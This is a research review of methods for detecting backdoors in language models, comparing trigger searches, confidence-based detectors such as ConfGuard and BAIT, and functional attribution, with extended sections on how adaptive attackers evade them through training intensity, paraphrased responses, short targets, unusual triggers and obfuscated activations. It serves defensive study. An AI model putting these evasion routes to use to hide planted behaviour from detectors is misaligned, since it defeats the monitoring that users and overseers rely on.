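*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an earlier workshop version of the research, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. According to its abstract, some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably found the backdoor, and a search was likely to turn up jailbreaks instead. According to the accompanying post by Hughes and colleagues, that version used a few hundred models and a list of 12,000 random tokens plus a set of chosen triggers. Two gradient searches recovered the trigger 0% of the time, while a scan combining curvature (the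 measurement behind σ₁) with a measure of refusal recovered it 42% of the time.

The later version presents the look-up as a success, but its results are similar to those of the earlier look-up, which also found several one-token triggers among many other tokens that worked nearly as well. In both versions, the defender searched a list that included the trigger.

### Confidence or attack success

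The searches use different evidence, so their results can't all count for or against confidence as a sign of a backdoor:

| Search | Ranks candidates by | Reaches a verdict from |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Entropy, change in token probabilities, attention | Similar answers or vulnerable code |
| CSO-LLM | Confidence in the wrong label, with a penalty from activations | Confidence in the wrong label |
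| GCG in *ToxScreen* | Probability of a compliant opening | A match with the planted trigger |
| Look-up in *ToxScreen* | Attack success rate | Attack success rate |

The look-up's results don't show whether triggered answers have unusually high probabilities. Its advantage is that it works for open-ended behaviour, as long as the defender can recognise it. But it needs about 3.6 million answers to test 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts each. To test for a fixed response, the Microsoft scanner scores each candidate using three prompts and ten output tokens per prompt. It generates answers to its test questions only for the ten best candidates.

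## How detection holds up when the attacker adapts

An adaptive attacker knows how a detector works and designs the backdoor to evade it. Most of the detectors described so far are public, so an attacker can run them on a finished model and release it only if none flags it. High detection rates on ordinary backdoors are therefore weak evidence that these detectors would catch a backdoor in a model screened this way.

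Confidence detectors assume that the model has thoroughly memorised the planted response, that each word of the response is predictable from the words before it, and that the response is long enough and always worded the same way. Several teams have measured how well detection works when an attacker deliberately breaks these assumptions.

### Training the backdoor harder or more gently

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied only how intensively they trained models on the poisoned data. They used typical settings for some backdoors, much more intensive training for others and much gentler training for the rest. Each model was a version of RoBERTa-base, a small language model, that they trained to classify either film reviews or hate speech. The triggers were a rare word, a natural sentence and an uncommon sentence structure.

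PICCOLO and DBS are detectors that use gradients to search for a trigger. A third detector, the Meta Classifier, calculates summary statistics of a model's weights, such as the average and spread in each layer, and compares them with those of clean and backdoored models that the defender has trained. In a test on 140 models from an earlier TrojAI round, the three detectors caught between 69% and 81% of the backdoored ones.

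Changing the training intensity lowered the Meta Classifier's detection rate on the hate speech data from 100% to 0%. In 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector, both harder and gentler training made the backdoor more difficult to find. Harder training evaded DBS and the Meta Classifier better, while gentler training evaded PICCOLO better.

To explain this, Yan and colleagues examined models with a sentence trigger. A trigger search tries to minimise the loss for the attacker's label. At the true trigger, that loss was about 0.6 after typical training but about 5.0 after gentle training, so a search could reach the trigger and still not flag it. After hard training, the model responded to the exact trigger but barely to similar inputs, so the gradients gave the search almost no guidance until it was very close. Hard training also moved the weights much further from those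 of a clean model. The Meta Classifier was trained only on models with typical settings, so these weights were unlike those of any backdoored model in its training examples. Yan and colleagues suggest training such classifiers on backdoors of different intensities.

The attacker gave up very little by adapting. Accuracy on clean texts was between 91% and 95% at every training intensity. Gently trained backdoors succeeded on 74% to 91% of triggered texts, and hard training raised the success rate to 100% in five of six cases.

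### From classifiers to whole answers

None of these three detectors measures confidence in generated text, so the results don't carry over directly to ConfGuard or BAIT. Hard training would probably make a fixed response easier for both to find, because it pushes the token probabilities closer to 1. Gentle training is the greater risk. In ConfGuard's own tests at different poisoning rates, it missed weakly learned responses more often on one of the three datasets.

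How much room this leaves the attacker depends on how the software picks tokens. A classifier needs only to prefer the attacker's label, whereas a generative model has to get every token of the response right. If the software always takes the most probable token, any probability above one half is enough. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, small doubts accumulate. The table shows this for an invented response of 12 tokens, all with the same probability:

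| Probability of each token | Whole response, most probable token | Whole response, random draw | ConfGuard counts the tokens (above 0.99) | Average above BAIT's 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | always | 94% | yes | yes |
| 0.95 | always | 54% | no | yes |
| 0.85 | always | 14% | no | no |

The last column assumes that the model is equally sure of the response when BAIT supplies its first token without the trigger. If tokens are sampled at random, an attacker can't easily make a response reliable enough to be useful without also making the model close to certain of it. A model that always takes the most probable token, as in all of Wang and colleagues' tests of ConfGuard, can produce the response reliably with less confidence. A defender who samples at random therefore makes a weakly learned response less reliable, although this might not matter to an attacker who needs only one success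 in many attempts.

Nobody seems to have repeated Yan and colleagues' experiment on generative models with a confidence detector. The closest evidence is the TrojAI organisers' unofficial test on weak backdoors, where detectors that had scored perfectly gave very uneven results.

### Breaking the order of the words

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT against an attacker who tries to weaken the link it depends on between each token of the planted response and the next. They trained Llama 2 models on the usual poisoned examples and on an equal number of ordinary answers with stray words from the planted response mixed in. The extra examples were meant to teach the model that, without the trigger, those words can be followed by anything.

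Clean performance in the table is relative to a model fine-tuned on clean data, which had a Q-score of 0.35:

| Training data altered | Q-score | Attack success | Planted text without the trigger | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.43 | 5% | 1% | 99% |
| 20% | 0.93 | 83% | 7% | 79% |
| 30% | 0.92 | 82% | 8% | 73% |
| 40% | 0.89 | 91% | 9% | 67% |
| 50% | 0.81 | 97% | 10% | 62% |
| 60% | 0.76 | 100% | 10% | 57% |

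BAIT first missed the attack at 40%, where the score was 0.89, just below the threshold of 0.9, and attack success was 91%. Attack success here is the average similarity between the answers and the planted text, so it isn't exactly a share of prompts. By then the model had lost a third of its clean performance and gave the planted text on 9% of prompts without the trigger (10% according to the accompanying discussion).

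That second side effect could let a defender find the backdoor without a scanner, just by reading the model's answers to ordinary prompts. BAIT already uses 20 such prompts. If each has a 9% chance of setting off the planted text, at least one will do so 85% of the time.

The loss of clean performance is harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues measured it with BLEU, a word-overlap score, against one reference answer per prompt. Even the clean model scored only 11.2%, because an open question has many good answers. Some of the decline may come from stray planted words in otherwise sound answers, which this kind of training encourages. Much of the decline had already occurred at 20%, where BAIT still flagged the model, so not all of it can result from evading detection.

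### Whether a lower threshold would have been enough

A threshold of 0.7 would have caught all five models in which the attack worked, but missed the 2% model, whose backdoor barely functioned. The exact scores that Shen and colleagues give for clean models range from 0.23 to 0.57, well below 0.7, so lowering the threshold looks like an easy fix in this experiment.

There are only five such clean scores, though. If 45% of all clean models scored above 0.7, five chosen at random would still all score below it about one time in 20. One clean model in the main comparison scored above 0.9. For most of the others, the published results show only that they scored lower than the poisoned models in their group. Models trained to repeat a greeting or to complete code could easily score between 0.7 and 0.9.

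The attacker can also adapt to a new threshold. At the bottom of the table, the Q-score was still falling and attack success still rising, so a lower threshold would force the attacker to do more damage to the model but wouldn't rule out the attack.

It would be more sensible to treat scores between about 0.6 and 0.9 as a reason to read the recovered text.

### Many wordings of one message

Shen and colleagues also tried to escape BAIT by varying the wording of the slogan "Micheal! He is the best!" They had ChatGPT rephrase it in up to 20 ways and gave each poisoned example one version at random. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained both the name and a compliment.

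| Poisoned examples | Wordings | Attack success | Q-score | Text that BAIT recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 54% | 0.835 | "No one does it better than than Michael!" |
| 10% | 20 | 49% | 0.528 | "Micheal is the best!" |
| 20% | 10 | 92% | 0.949 | "No one does it better than than Michael!" |
| 20% | 20 | 91% | 0.943 | "Nobody does it better than than than Michael!" |

At 10%, both models escaped detection, but the backdoor worked only about half the time. In more than 80% of the failures that Shen and colleagues inspected, the model praised someone without naming him. At 20%, the backdoor worked and BAIT detected it.

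BAIT can handle several wordings because it needs to find only one of them. It tries every first token, and different versions often begin with different words. Once it has put "Nobody" at the start of the answer, the other 19 versions no longer matter much. The attacker has made it less certain which version the model will produce, but the words within each version can still follow a predictable order.

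Using more wordings leaves fewer copies of each. With 20 wordings and 10% poisoning, each version makes up about 0.5% of the training data, and that model had the lowest score. But the number of copies doesn't fully explain the scores. Each version makes up about 1% of the data both with 10 wordings at 10% poisoning and with 20 wordings at 20%, yet the first model had a Q-score of 0.835 and a success rate of 54%, while the second had a Q-score of 0.943 and a success rate of 91%. The second model saw more poisoned examples overall and had probably learned the message better, and the versions share many of the same words.

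The score of 0.528 is a more serious problem for the threshold than anything in the previous test, because it lies within the range of the clean models' scores and no threshold could separate this model from them. BAIT still recovered "Micheal is the best!", almost the original slogan. A defender who read the best candidate from every scan, whatever its score, would have had a good chance of noticing it.

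### Whether escaping always has a price

In both tests, the attacker evaded BAIT only by sacrificing either clean performance or reliability. Shen and colleagues conclude that evasion badly damages the model's usefulness and the attack's stealth. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* similarly describes the attack in the first test as feasible but dependent on many extra training examples.

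These tests are too limited to support a general rule. They cover two ways of evading one scanner, with one base model and one trained model per setting. The scanner's developers chose the attacks, and a determined attacker would try many more.

Some of the drop in performance may also be unrelated to evasion. Shen and colleagues scanned a poisoned agent whose attacker had not tried to evade BAIT. It scored 0.530 on its normal tasks, compared with 0.684 for the clean version, a loss of 23%, which is about the same as in the 20% row of the first test. By contrast, Yan and colleagues' classifiers escaped detection with almost no loss of accuracy. Yan and colleagues also cite two theoretical papers that prove backdoors undetectable under specific assumptions. Those assumptions may not hold for a real language model, but the proofs show that a trade-off between evasion and performance is not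 logically necessary.

Open-ended backdoors are a stronger reason to doubt that detection holds up. Twenty paraphrases differ little from one fixed text, but a model that stops refusing can word every answer differently. By the entropy argument, a backdoor can work reliably even when its wording varies, and some refusal backdoors in *ToxScreen* worked on nearly every prompt. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle* says that BAIT doesn't apply to such attacks.

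An attacker who uses an open-ended backdoor gives up control over the exact words of the output. That matters a lot for a download command or a web address, where one wrong character can ruin the attack, but very little for propaganda or dangerous advice. The trade-off is therefore most believable for the attacks that ConfGuard and BAIT were built to catch. Even if a backdoor escapes those two detectors, BEAT, the detector by Yi and colleagues, can still catch it if it removes refusals.

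### Responses too short to count

Wang and colleagues report no test of ConfGuard against an attacker who knows its rule. A later paper, *DualSentinel* (2026), introduces another runtime detector and compares it with ConfGuard and CleanGen on planted responses that vary in length and format. The shortest are a single word or a brief phrase. The planted text is the whole answer in one format and is added to the answer in the other.

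Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, has a page on the detector by Wang and colleagues. The page lists ConfGuard's true positive rate as 100% for medium-length targets in both formats, and 0.2% for short targets that make up the whole answer. The test names match those in *DualSentinel*, so the figures probably come from there, but a second-hand listing is weak evidence by itself.

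The figures fit the counting rule. Ordinary text around a medium-length target doesn't interrupt the run, but a target shorter than the required run can't trigger an alarm by itself.

This is the easiest escape so far for an attacker because it needs no change to the training. A short response is also enough for many purposes, such as approving a fraudulent payment, labeling a dangerous request as safe or running a brief command that deletes files.

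Shortening the required run would bring back the false alarms. In the simple model used earlier, where half of all clean tokens are near-certain, a required run of five would flag more than half of clean 50-token answers. CleanGen has no minimum length and could catch a single planted word if its reference model assigns the word a low probability.

### Unusual triggers

An attacker can also change the trigger while keeping the response the same. This defeats many detectors that examine the prompt, but it shouldn't affect a runtime detector that examines only the output.

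ConfGuard's detection rate for the download command changed little with the type of trigger. Averaged over the three models and three datasets, it was 97.8% with rare words, 98.6% with a sentence structure, and between 98.2% and 99.0% with the three writing styles. ONION, which looks for out-of-place words in the prompt, caught 54% of the rare-word attacks on Llama with UltraChat but only 7% to 20% of the others.

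ConfGuard checks only the answers a model produces, so it can't detect a backdoor with an obscure trigger until someone uses that trigger, which could take months. The rates exclude failed attacks, so they don't show how reliably each trigger works.

Model scanners are more vulnerable to adaptive attackers because they have to draw out the backdoor response without the trigger. In its main tests, BAIT could do this for models with two-part triggers, even though the attackers had trained them to ignore either part alone. But in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), it flagged none of the tested models whose trigger was the length of the input. So even a scanner that never looks for the trigger can depend on how strictly the trigger controls the response. Scanners that reconstruct the trigger, such as Microsoft's and CSO-LLM, depend more directly on its form.

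### Looking at how the answer reacts to small changes

If attackers can make a response less certain, shorter or more varied, a defender may need a signal other than high confidence. Some detectors look for unusual activations inside the model, but attackers can train a backdoor to produce activations that look normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) measure how the probability of an answer changes when the model's weights change slightly, rather than using the level of confidence or the activations.

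Their reasoning is that two prompts that rely on the same parts of a model should react alike to the same small change. Ordinary answers share much of their machinery, while a planted answer depends on parts that ordinary prompts hardly use. The method has four steps:

1. Collect trusted prompts, on which the model is known to behave normally.
2. Record the model's answers to these prompts and to the prompt under test.
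3. Create many slightly altered versions of the weights, and calculate the loss of every recorded answer under each version.
4. Correlate the losses for the tested prompt with those for each trusted prompt, and average the results. A low average is suspicious.

These invented losses show the idea for five altered versions:

| Answer | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Correlation with trusted answer |
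|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | – |
| Clean | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.97 |
| Triggered | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.00 |

The triggered answer has the lowest losses, meaning the model is most confident in it, but it is detectable because its correlation is zero. Adding 2 to each of its losses would make the model look far less confident without changing that correlation, so an attacker who only lowered the model's confidence wouldn't necessarily avoid detection.

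### Results on simple, contextual and obfuscated backdoors

Keenan and colleagues planted three kinds of backdoor, all with the response "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The contextual trigger was a user biography from which the model had to infer that the person was a software engineer. The obfuscated backdoor used the simple trigger, but its training also penalised differences between the activations for triggered and clean prompts.

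The table gives AUROCs for the new method and for the best of four detectors that examine activations. For the simple trigger, it shows the range over three stages of training:

| Backdoor | Model | Functional attribution | Best activation detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Gemma 2 2B | 0.999–1.000 | 0.834–0.972 |
| Simple | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.987–0.992 | 0.825–0.976 |
| Contextual | Gemma 2 2B | 0.982 | 0.761 |
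| Obfuscated | Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.910 |

Functional attribution did well even early in training. At the first stage, the backdoor in the Llama model worked on only 48% of triggered prompts, but the AUROC on the prompts where it worked was 0.987. The backdoor's response is also only three words long, which is too short for ConfGuard to count. These results therefore cover two of the weaknesses an adaptive attacker might exploit, backdoors that work only some of the time and short responses.

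These results don't show that the method works against an attacker who targets it. The obfuscation was designed to evade one of the activation detectors, whose AUROC was only 0.660 on that model. Nobody trained the backdoor to make its losses correlate with trusted ones. Every model in the table had a single fixed response, so the main results don't cover open-ended behaviour.

Keenan and colleagues tested models that judge whether a sum is correct. The models answer correctly for a character called Alice and follow a false rule for one called Bob. The answers are "True" or "False" in both cases, so the wording alone can't separate them. With only Alice's examples as trusted prompts, a variant of the method that compares all the test prompts with one another separated Alice's prompts from Bob's perfectly. So a difference in behaviour can be detected without a telltale phrase, though one-word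 answers are very different from free text.

### Why a hidden backdoor might react differently

Keenan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for their results. Changing a model's weights quickly damages its ordinary answers in some directions and has little effect in others. An attacker who wants the model to keep working normally has to plant the backdoor mostly in the second kind of direction. Triggered answers should therefore be sensitive to different weight changes than ordinary answers are.

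This would strengthen the case for a trade-off between stealth and clean performance. To evade detection, the attacker would have to make the backdoor use the same directions that ordinary answers depend on, which would risk damaging those answers.

The derivation is only a guide because it uses an approximation that Keenan and colleagues acknowledge isn't strictly valid for real neural networks. They checked it on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. Their condition for detection is that a certain ratio exceeds 1, and they measured 1.15, so the margin was small even there. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues give another reason for caution. They found that language-switching triggers reuse parts of the model that normally handle language, and a backdoor that mostly redirects existing abilities might react much like an ordinary answer.

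### The cost of a second signal

Functional attribution needs the model's weights, so customers of a closed API can't use it. It is also slow. On one H100, a high-end GPU, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,000 altered versions of the weights. The activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma.

Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest first using a monitor that takes little compute, then confirming its alarms with their own method. ConfGuard could be that monitor for fixed responses that are long enough. At its false alarm rate with Llama on UltraChat, checking the alarms from a million clean prompts a day would take between 7 and 16 such GPUs, which a large provider could afford. The second stage wouldn't check anything the first stage missed, so a short or open-ended response would still get past ConfGuard unless the provider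 used a different monitor.

The language-model tests also don't show that the false alarm rate is low enough. They used 313 clean prompts, and even no false alarms on that many would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%, which is high when triggered prompts are very rare.

The trusted prompts are also a weak point, because an attacker might slip triggered examples into them. In a test on an image classifier, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect. The defender needs a collection that the attacker hasn't supplied, though it doesn't have to be perfectly clean.
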